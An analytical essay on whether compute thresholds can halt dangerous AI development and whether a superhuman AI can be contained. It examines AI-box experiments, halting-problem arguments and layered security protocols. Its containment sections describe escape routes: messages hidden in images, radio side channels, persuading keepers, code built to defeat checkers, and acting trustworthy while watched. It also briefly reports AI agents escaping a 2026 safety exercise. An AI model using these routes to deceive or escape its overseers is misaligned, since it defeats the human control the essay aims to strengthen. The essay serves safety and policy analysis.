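Developers can undermine a compute threshold without matching the brain's efficiency. They only need to keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, as they have for years. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it includes better data, network designs and training procedures.

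The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. If a model takes C FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes C ÷ r^t. For a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now, a threefold yearly fall gives:

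- after one year, 3.3 × 10^23
- after two years, 1.1 × 10^23
- after three years, 3.7 × 10^22
- after four years, 1.2 × 10^22

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it falls a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, in about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train a model that was just over MIRI's legal limit when the treaty took effect, without telling the authorities, unless the coalition had lowered its thresholds or slowed the research behind this decline.

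The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which give very different timelines. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate for the compute needed for a capability to fall from 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs of 2025, to 10^21. A single RTX 4090 could do about 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of its top speed, though the model might not fit in its memory.

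| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

Barnett, who favours restrictions, accepts that compute limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the slowest of these rates, that point is about a decade away for 2025 frontier models, and further away for models that need more compute.

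When MIRI proposed the threshold, it was already close to the compute used to train useful models. Scher and colleagues note that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls threefold each year, a developer could train one within the threshold after about a year and a half.

### What the figures from 2026 measure

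Two striking numbers from late 2026 suggest that progress has sped up, but neither measures training compute.

The price of running AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price falls fastest when a level of ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found yearly falls between tenfold and a thousandfold, and another that found only about threefold on a difficult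 mathematics competition.

Putting 13 into the formula above would be a mistake, because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. This implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves an eight- or ninefold fall to explain. Some of that may come from competition, since companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until rivals catch up, and some may come from companies selling at a loss with investors' money.

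More importantly, developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. They train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Frontier developers use up to a hundred times the most efficient ratio of data to model size, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). So the price of using AI could fall steeply while the compute needed to train it stayed the same or rose. The 13-fold figure, set out in full for the period since 2023 in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is better evidence about limits on inference than about limits on training.

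The other number is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model uses the preceding words to assign a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct word or fragment a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would score zero.

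In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published these scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

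OpenAI might have achieved this with better algorithms, better data, more compute or some mixture of them. Raschka points out that its chart does not give the training compute for each model, so outsiders cannot work out how much the compute needed for a given loss has fallen. The acceleration may also be temporary. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. That fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, before the sudden improvement. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which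 Mowshowitz doubts.

The threefold estimate remains the best-established figure for training compute, but it is probably too low for today because it covers a period before AI did much AI research and leaves out post-training. Still, the evidence from 2026 doesn't justify replacing it with 13 or multiplying it by seven.

### Training on many small clusters

A group that cannot hide a large cluster might use many small ones. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and combine their adjustments to the model's weights after every step, which requires extremely fast connections between them. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps before sharing its changes, so much slower connections between sites are enough.

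Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP on MIRI's faster assumptions. Seven clusters of that size could do it in three and a half months if communication between them caused no delay, and the chips would cost about $3.5 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 700 clusters and $350 million. A wealthy government could easily afford that, but it would also have to hide 700 sites, their electricity use and their staff. The draft treaty's limit also covers networked chips, but the authorities would have to notice that the chips were connected.

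Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, although a skilled group might disguise them, and that intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Barnett also suggests that governments could reduce the size of cluster people may own without inspection, but this would mean monitoring many more people.

The most promising idea is a cap on memory. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and training usually needs several times as much memory as the weights alone. A site with sixteen H100s would have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. It could run such a model but would struggle to train it by the usual distributed methods, which need a full copy of the model at each site. Researchers might get around this by splitting one model across several sites, but the sites would have to exchange data much more often and would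 be easier to detect.

### Longer thinking and home computers

Some recent gains have come from outside pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which developers reward good answers. The o3 model also spends far longer working through a problem before it replies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

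A rule on total training FLOP would count the reinforcement learning but not the extra thinking. Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only when it thinks for a very long time, this may take so much compute that only a large cluster could manage it, and inspectors would already be watching large clusters. This protection weakens as inference requires less compute. If the compute behind an answer fell by even half as much as its price did on the science exam, a task that needed a thousand chips at the start of 2025 would have needed about three by mid-2026.

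People can already run good models at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including tests of scientific and general knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. If the lag stayed that short, governments would have at most a year between when a dangerous ability first appeared in a laboratory and when it reached home computers.

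The lag may be longer in 2026. The leading open models no longer fit on home computers, since a terabyte of weights would fill the memory of more than 40 RTX 4090s, so people at home have to use smaller models. OpenAI's pretraining has also improved much faster since February than it did in 2025, and the smaller models may or may not have kept up.

The lag is weaker evidence against MIRI's plan than it appears, because companies use large clusters to train the models that people run at home. Training gpt-oss-120B took five times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and a halt would stop companies from making its successors. People could still run every already released model on home computers, and would get better results as they found better ways to use them. But a steady supply of new models would depend on illegal training, or on algorithms efficient enough to bring training within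 the limit.

### Why the limits might still hold for a while

The argument from algorithmic progress assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods during a halt, but they might not if finding them takes large experiments. About half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed at least eight H100-equivalents to develop. Patel and Han explain that training can become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and that much research on model design has gone into fixing such problems. A researcher with sixteen chips would never run into many of these problems and could not test solutions to them. If gw is right about OpenAI's difficulties, even a rich company with excellent staff can spend two years failing to make a larger run work.

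Some improvements may also help only at large scale, which would make them nearly useless to someone training in secret on a small cluster. Patel and Han measured progress at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about seven years, rather than 4.2, to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP.

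The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that a halt would hold. Most of the gain at small scale came from data, and Patel and Han think that careful data selection matters more for small models than for large ones, so small secret projects would benefit most. Sixteen H100s could complete even the largest experiment in under half an hour, so nobody would need a big cluster to keep improving data this way. Patel and Han also repeat a point by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do this work by trial and error, training models on different data and seeing which did best.

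Limits on research could slow the fall in the compute requirement. Scher guesses that at most a tenth of the research would continue. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall would take about 42 years instead of 4.2. That is surely too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could still use everything already published, and one unusually good idea could save years of work. Barnett also warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems did the research, and the systems that the draft leaves in use may already be good enough to help.

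Byrnes doubts that responsible governments could use smarter AI to defend everyone else from small secret projects. The argument for this defence is that a large data centre will always run a smarter AI than a gaming computer will, so small projects matter less than they seem to. But an AI good enough to design a deadly virus is dangerous however clever its opponents are, and governments with powerful tools often fail to use them well. A halt would make defence harder in one respect, because the defenders' lead would shrink every year as law-abiding developers stayed at a fixed level of training and people who broke the law kept improving.

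Still, a limit that fails after some years may be worth having until then, and the coalition could tighten it in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, each tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, three cuts would offset a little over six years and lower the threshold to 10^21 FLOP, which one gaming card can perform in a year. To go lower, the authorities would have to police ordinary computers. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, they would reach that point in three years.

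That is a serious objection to any plan that relies on counting chips for decades, which is how long MIRI thinks a halt might have to last. It is a much weaker objection to a five-year halt, provided safety researchers could use the time well and algorithms did not improve much faster than they did before 2024.

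## The case that a superhuman AI cannot be contained

If limits on chips and training fail, people will have to contain a superintelligence that somebody has already built. Those who think this is impossible make three main arguments. The first is that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless, so its owners will open some channel to the outside. The second is that a clever enough AI could then talk its keepers into releasing it. The third is that no procedure can work out in advance which programs will do harm. This third argument has the least bearing on containment in practice, although it sounds the most conclusive because it comes with a mathematical proof.

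### A box that lets nothing out

People build an AI to get something from it, such as a drug, a piece of software or an answer. An AI with no outputs might be harmless, but it would be useless to its owners. Once they read its answers, it has some influence on the world, because people act on what they read. The owners can usually also give the AI an internet connection or more computing power, so it could escape by persuading them, without defeating the software that confines it.

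Even if developers put the AI in a simulated world and only observed it, an AI that suspected it was being watched could behave in whatever way would win their trust. Developers would therefore also have to keep information about people out of the simulation. Even then, oddities in the simulated world might reveal that somebody had designed it. Today's language models are very far from meeting this condition, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

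*The AGI Containment Problem* gives more mundane examples. An AI that produces images might hide messages in them or exploit a bug in the software that displays them. It might also send radio signals by varying its calculations, because computer circuits emit faint interference as they work. The paper suggests that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should talk freely with an untrusted AI, and that at a still higher level, operators should handle even its log files with great care.

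An AI's keepers could limit how much information it can send out. If it can only choose among four answers to a question, each choice conveys at most two bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. A hundred answers carry at most 200 bits, or about 25 characters of ordinary computer text, which is far too little to transmit a copy of the AI and hardly enough for an emotional appeal. But somebody has to write the four options beforehand, so the AI can never offer an idea that its keepers hadn't thought of. Two bits can also do damage if they decide which of four drugs a million people receive. *The AGI Containment Problem* accepts that restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it. However, it classes such measures as "heavy" because they severely reduce the AI's usefulness, and it questions whether developers in a competitive field would adopt them.

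So perfect isolation and usefulness conflict, but this doesn't mean that every useful output gives the AI a way to escape. Much depends on whether people can check an answer without trusting the AI that gave it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a technique called proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules and a simple checker confirms the proof. A false proof will fail the check, however clever or dishonest the program's writer is. But few valuable questions have answers that can be checked this way. Nobody can tell from a chemical formula that a drug will still be harmless after thirty years of use, and a plan for reforming an economy is even harder to check.

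Owners who accepted only answers they could check would give up much of what they built the AI for, while a less careful rival would get more from a similar system. The usefulness argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies would adopt a strict box and keep it closed, but a much weaker reason to think that such a box would fail.

### Talking the keeper round

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that the person guarding a boxed AI might be a weak point in its containment. People kept telling him that they would refuse to release an AI, whatever it told them. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the doubter as its keeper, and to pay the keeper if he failed to persuade them to let him out. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

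After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The keeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The person playing the AI can't offer real money, make real threats, or win by tricking the keeper into typing the words of release. But the keeper must stay in the conversation, decide alone, and accept whatever test results the AI's player announces. If the keeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can declare that the AI has supplied one.

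The players may reveal only the outcome, because Yudkowsky thinks people who read a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for it. He is probably right, but the rule also means that outsiders cannot tell why he won. He may have used an argument that a real AI could use, or one that works only in a game, such as telling a keeper who worries about AI that a win for the AI would make other people take the danger seriously.

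Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him. The keeper who lost the first of these games had set out to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Another enthusiast had won three games and lost three by the end of 2013.

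Yudkowsky's own record is thus three wins in five games. His keepers were people already interested in his ideas, far from a random sample of humanity. Even if they had been a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games are evidence against one kind of overconfidence. Yudkowsky aimed them at people who could not imagine changing their minds, and the first two keepers changed theirs within an evening. Otherwise, the games are weak evidence either way. His two losses are not reassuring, since a superintelligence would be far more capable than a man and could have months instead of a couple of hours. His wins are also a poor guide to how a careful laboratory would fare, because he played against a single keeper who chatted freely and had sole power to release the AI.

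A laboratory could make sure that nobody who talks to the AI has the means to release it, or require three people to agree. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of persuading each person, and those chances were independent, it would have a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three. But the chances would not be independent, because an argument that works on one colleague may well work on the next, and the AI could learn from its failures. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of keepers, but left other people to run them.

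### The halting problem

The third argument starts from the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. A program that adds two numbers finishes almost at once, and one that counts upward with no instruction to stop never does, but other cases are much harder. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If such a number exists, anyone who watches for long enough will see the program stop. But if none exists, watching can never establish that the program runs forever, because it might always stop at the next number. Knowing the answer in advance would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

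The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was that it stops, and stop if the prediction was that it runs forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program either way.

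Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, apply this result to dangerous AI. They suppose that somebody has a procedure called Harm, which takes any program and input and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. They then show that Harm could do something impossible:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody knows whether T will stop.
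2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm cannot exist.

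Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if a control strategy can block it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. Doing this perfectly would require the answers that Harm was supposed to give, so containment in this sense is impossible too. The argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world.

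### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but its definition of containment demands much more than safety. A keeper that refuses to run anything doubtful would never let harm through, yet it would fail the definition because some of the refused programs are harmless. Pérez-Acle shows that although no keeper can clear every safe program, a keeper can have a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to run and no dangerous ones, provided those obligations are modest enough. The Linux operating system already guards its core this way. It accepts small add-on programs only if a checker can prove them safe, and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

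For ordinary programs, cautious safety checks leave few cases undecided. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, where one instruction stood for the forbidden act. Methods that classified a program only when there was proof settled the safety of 98.2 percent of them and were never wrong. In a further 2.2 million random programs, mostly longer, only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden act, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every one known to do so.

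These reassuring figures apply to programs that nobody designed to beat the test. Pérez-Acle also wrote a program to defeat each of eight checkers, modeled on Turing's contrary program. Each program got a prediction about itself from its checker and then did the opposite. Only the checker that simulated its program for the whole time allowed predicted correctly. The other seven were wrong at every time limit. A superintelligence trying to get dangerous code past its overseers would presumably write programs like these.

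The keepers would respond by refusing more programs, but as programs grow, they would have to refuse a larger share of the harmless ones. Among the simplest models Pérez-Acle studied, which had three internal states, the crudest safe list admitted 72 percent of the harmless ones. With five states, it admitted 47 percent. Better lists would admit more, but a keeper of something as complicated as a superintelligence might have to refuse nearly everything useful.

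An engineer also has more freedom than the keeper in the proof, who must judge any program it is given. Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their reply to the proof on this limit in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that developers should assemble an AI from parts they have proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety, instead of trying to certify a finished system of unknown design.

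An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes its calculation. Melo and colleagues suggest that a second program could inspect each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Both programs are certain to finish, so the halting problem does not apply. It applies again when developers run the model in a loop to make an agent, because the agent may then keep working indefinitely. A limit on the number of steps would fix that. A much harder problem is writing the program that recognises an unacceptable output, because nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough.

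Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they think a machine that is supposed to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the state of the world and be able to run any program, so such methods would not work on it. Here they again rely on the usefulness argument rather than the mathematics, because how much good a restricted AI could do is a practical question unrelated to the halting problem.

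The halting problem can be solved in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite, while the proof assumes unlimited memory. One can run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. This method is impractical because a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, do roughly as much work as running the program.

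A better objection is that the proof is not specific to superintelligence. If the harmful instruction instead copies the program into other people's files, the same five steps show that no antivirus software can recognise every virus without ever making a mistake. People use antivirus software anyway, and it stops many attacks. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people are right to use their phones even though nobody can prove that launching an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able and willing to do, and computability theory adds little to it.

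People can also solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, which is one that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, about 40 programs with five states were still unresolved. Researchers believed these ran forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case of that size. This is only modest encouragement, because it took decades of work on programs far simpler than any AI.

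Most importantly, the proof is about predicting what an AI will do, and containment doesn't require prediction. A prison officer can lock every cell at night without knowing which prisoners would attack someone. Step 2 even assumes that T can't hurt anybody while it runs in isolation, so the proof cannot also establish that isolation is futile. The same objection applies to newer arguments such as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if an AI is unpredictable, its keepers can still know that it has no network connection.

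### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy makes a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. He argues from evidence in several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, whether they confine it or try to give it good goals. He thinks they can at best make AI *safer*, which isn't good enough for him because he sees no such thing as partial safety when a failure could end humanity. He also complains that researchers work on the control problem without having shown that it has a solution, which computer scientists would normally check first.

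The complaint is fair, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, on this point. A claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky adds that when he calls something impossible, he only means that he can't see a way to do it.

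Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control weaker systems too. But people might fail to control a self-improving superintelligence and still succeed with a system somewhat better than the best human experts. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is completely controllable, and leaves the cases in between for later work. He also co-wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*, which concluded in 2016 that several layers of ordinary security could go a considerable way towards containing an AGI in practice. He expects people to face the hardest case eventually as technology advances. That will happen only if they keep building stronger systems, so his argument is a better reason to restrict development in advance than to give up on containment.

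His rejection of partial safety is right if the risk stays constant. If an AI had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, humanity's chance of surviving a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. But suppose the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year as the people containing the AI learned from their mistakes. The total risk over all future years would then be less than 2 percent, even though no year would be perfectly safe. Imperfect control might therefore be enough if people survive its failures and learn from them.

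### Whether the first failure would be final

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would not get to learn in this way. The LessWrong post *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes the central argument from the book's online resources. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must still hold under different conditions, once the AI could kill them if it preferred to. They can practise only on AIs that are not yet that powerful. If something goes wrong after that, there may be nobody left to correct it.

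The argument is about an AI's goals, but it applies equally to boxes. Engineers usually secure locks and networks by watching people break into them and fixing the weaknesses. They could test a box on many AIs too weak to escape and still not know whether it would hold a stronger one.

The best reply comes from Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes her as saying that "we'll have more than one shot at the goal" if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. Each system would then be only a little more capable than the last, so people would see smaller failures before they faced a fatal one. In a comment on that essay, Collier added that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and everything before it.

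Defenders of the book answer that a threshold exists even if progress towards it is smooth. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* grants that an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try because it expected stronger AIs later, which would give people a warning. But an AI that was 95 percent sure of winning would still put them in a situation they had never faced. This is correct, but steady progress would let people gather experience much closer to the threshold. They already have some from the OpenAI agents that escaped during a safety exercise in 2026 without causing a catastrophe. The worry is that such experience comes from AIs that act too early. A more capable one might behave well until it was confident of success, leaving the people trying to contain it with no failures to learn from.

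The period just before AI becomes superhuman could matter a great deal. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *The Problem*, estimated that an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AGI before it became obviously superintelligent. The estimate is informal, but someone who accepted it and had put the risk at 90 percent would lower it to 30 percent. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three open questions on which the book's thesis depends. The other two are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

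How confident anyone needs to be depends on the decision. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argues, much as Scher and colleagues do, from at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill responds that the book argues for something much stronger. He is right about the book, but the weaker claim is enough for a government to forbid a company to test a new containment measure on a superintelligence. The government would need something much closer to the stronger claim to conclude that research on better containment was a waste of money.

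## The case that a superhuman AI can be held in check

In 2025, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, hypothesised that people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence. Such an AI would still run on computers and obey the laws of physics, so engineers could build defences around things that intelligence can't change. They therefore want more research on containment.

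People who think a superhuman AI can be held in check want safeguards that deny it part of what it is after, slow its attempts to get the rest, and expose those attempts. They do not expect a perfect defence. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it would hold out against a skilled burglar with good tools, because it only needs to hold until a guard arrives.

Some of the proposed limits come from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a 256-bit key. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Greater intelligence does not shorten that search, but it might reveal a mathematical shortcut that makes the search unnecessary. For most ciphers, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

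Information theory also limits how much anyone can learn from a signal. If a signal contains no information about a secret, even an infinitely intelligent reader can't learn the secret from it. An AI's actions in the physical world are limited too, because it needs machines or people to move anything, and both take time and energy.

### How security engineers describe a defence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from computer security. A primitive is a basic building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as a steel wall or a cipher. A protocol is a set of rules for combining primitives, such as requiring a customer to prove her identity before the bank sends her confidential information. Practices are the habits and constraints that keep a protocol usable by people, who forget passwords and prop doors open. A threat model is a precise description of what the attacker can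 do.

The threat model matters most in arguments about superintelligence. If the attacker can do anything, every defence fails and engineers have nothing to work on. With a threat model that lists particular abilities, they can add the abilities one at a time and find out which of them break the defence. This is better than arguing about whether a superintelligence would be "smart enough" to escape. But people have to write the list, and a superintelligence may have abilities that nobody thought to include.

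### Alice, Bob and the eavesdropper

In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's abilities grow step by step, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time.

AIvan can break into Alice and Bob's computers and find the keys stored there, so they switch to keeping their keys on devices that never connect to a network. AIvan then has to reach a device physically or get a person to do so.

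An AI that controls a nearby receiver might also reconstruct a key from the faint radio signals that circuits emit. Alice and Bob therefore encrypt and decrypt inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such signals.

AIvan might attack the mathematics instead. Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. Alice and Bob can switch to post-quantum algorithms, which depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

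At the last step, AIvan may have discovered mathematics or physics unknown to people. Alice and Bob then use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

Each defence makes AIvan spend more time, computing power or energy, and gives the humans more chances to notice. But the example also makes defence easier, because Alice and Bob know that AIvan exists, want to keep him out, and have only one message to protect. Bob must also read the message eventually, and AIvan can then try to persuade him.

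### Five keepers

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels, meaning ways to get around a protocol without breaking its mathematics. They hypothesise that persuasion is never certain to work, and that an AI that relies on it risks being discovered. A protocol can exploit this by requiring several people to act together.

Suppose that five people must all agree before anyone can open a system, and that an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each one. If the five chances are independent, the AI persuades all of them with probability

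0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percent.

If whatever persuades one keeper persuades them all, the probability that they all fail is 30 percent, and the last four keepers add no protection.

Real keepers would fall somewhere in between, and even a little correlation does most of the damage. Suppose the keepers decide independently 90 percent of the time, and all decide alike the other 10 percent, perhaps because the same forged order has reached everyone. The AI then succeeds with probability

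0.9 × 0.24% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.2 percent,

which is 13 times the figure for independent keepers. Ten keepers instead of five would only reduce it to 3.0 percent. A laboratory in this position should spend its money on making the keepers less alike, for example by giving them different employers and separate sources of information.

Not knowing how persuasive the AI is has a similar effect. If its chance of persuading each keeper is equally likely to be 50 percent for all five or 10 percent for all five, the average is still 30 percent, but the chance that all five give in rises to 1.6 percent.

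How correlated the keepers' failures are depends on how AI persuasion works. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* explores the assumption that it does not pass from person to person, so an AI might win over Alice, but Alice could not then win over Bob by the same method. The AI would then have to talk to every keeper itself, which a laboratory could prevent by giving only one of them access to it. The post also distinguishes an AI that slowly builds trust through charm from one that finds an adversarial input, a stimulus that exploits a quirk of the brain. If the AI relied on charm, colleagues might notice that Alice had become oddly fond of it. An adversarial input that worked on most brains would defeat five keepers as easily as one, but nobody knows whether people have such a weakness.

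Mathematics can enforce the rule that all five must agree. Alice gives four keepers a string of random digits each, and gives the fifth the secret key combined with all four strings. Any four keepers together hold only random digits, so even a superintelligence that persuaded four would learn nothing about the key. But if one keeper dies or loses their string, the key can't be recovered. Organisations often prefer a scheme in which any three of the five are enough. If the AI has an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each keeper, its chance of persuading at least three is 16 percent, which is 67 times its chance of persuading all five.

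An AI that approached the five keepers one at a time would have a 70 percent chance of being refused by the first, who could then raise the alarm. This is a strong deterrent if the keepers recognise what the AI is asking for, but a much weaker one if each believes he is approving routine maintenance.

### Barten's objections

Otto Barten supports hardening in principle, but argues that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on safeguards that people already defeat. Stuxnet crossed an air gap. A Faraday cage blocks radio waves, but someone can still talk an employee into opening the door. Limiting how much data leaves a building does little to protect a short password. Criminals routinely get around encryption by tricking someone who has the key. If people can do all this, Barten sees no reason to expect the same measures to stop a superintelligence.

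Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that they never expected any one of these measures to hold, and that they count on several together to slow an attacker down and reveal the attack. That is a fair reply, but they still lack a good estimate of how often the defences would fail. Engineers know roughly how often human intruders get through a given defence, but that rate is only a minimum for a superintelligence.

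Time is another difficulty for the RAND approach, because experts must keep testing their defences as AI improves, and replacing equipment can take years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an August 2026 open letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Those attacks would come mostly from people using near-future AI. A hospital that can't prepare for them in time is unlikely to be ready for a superintelligence.

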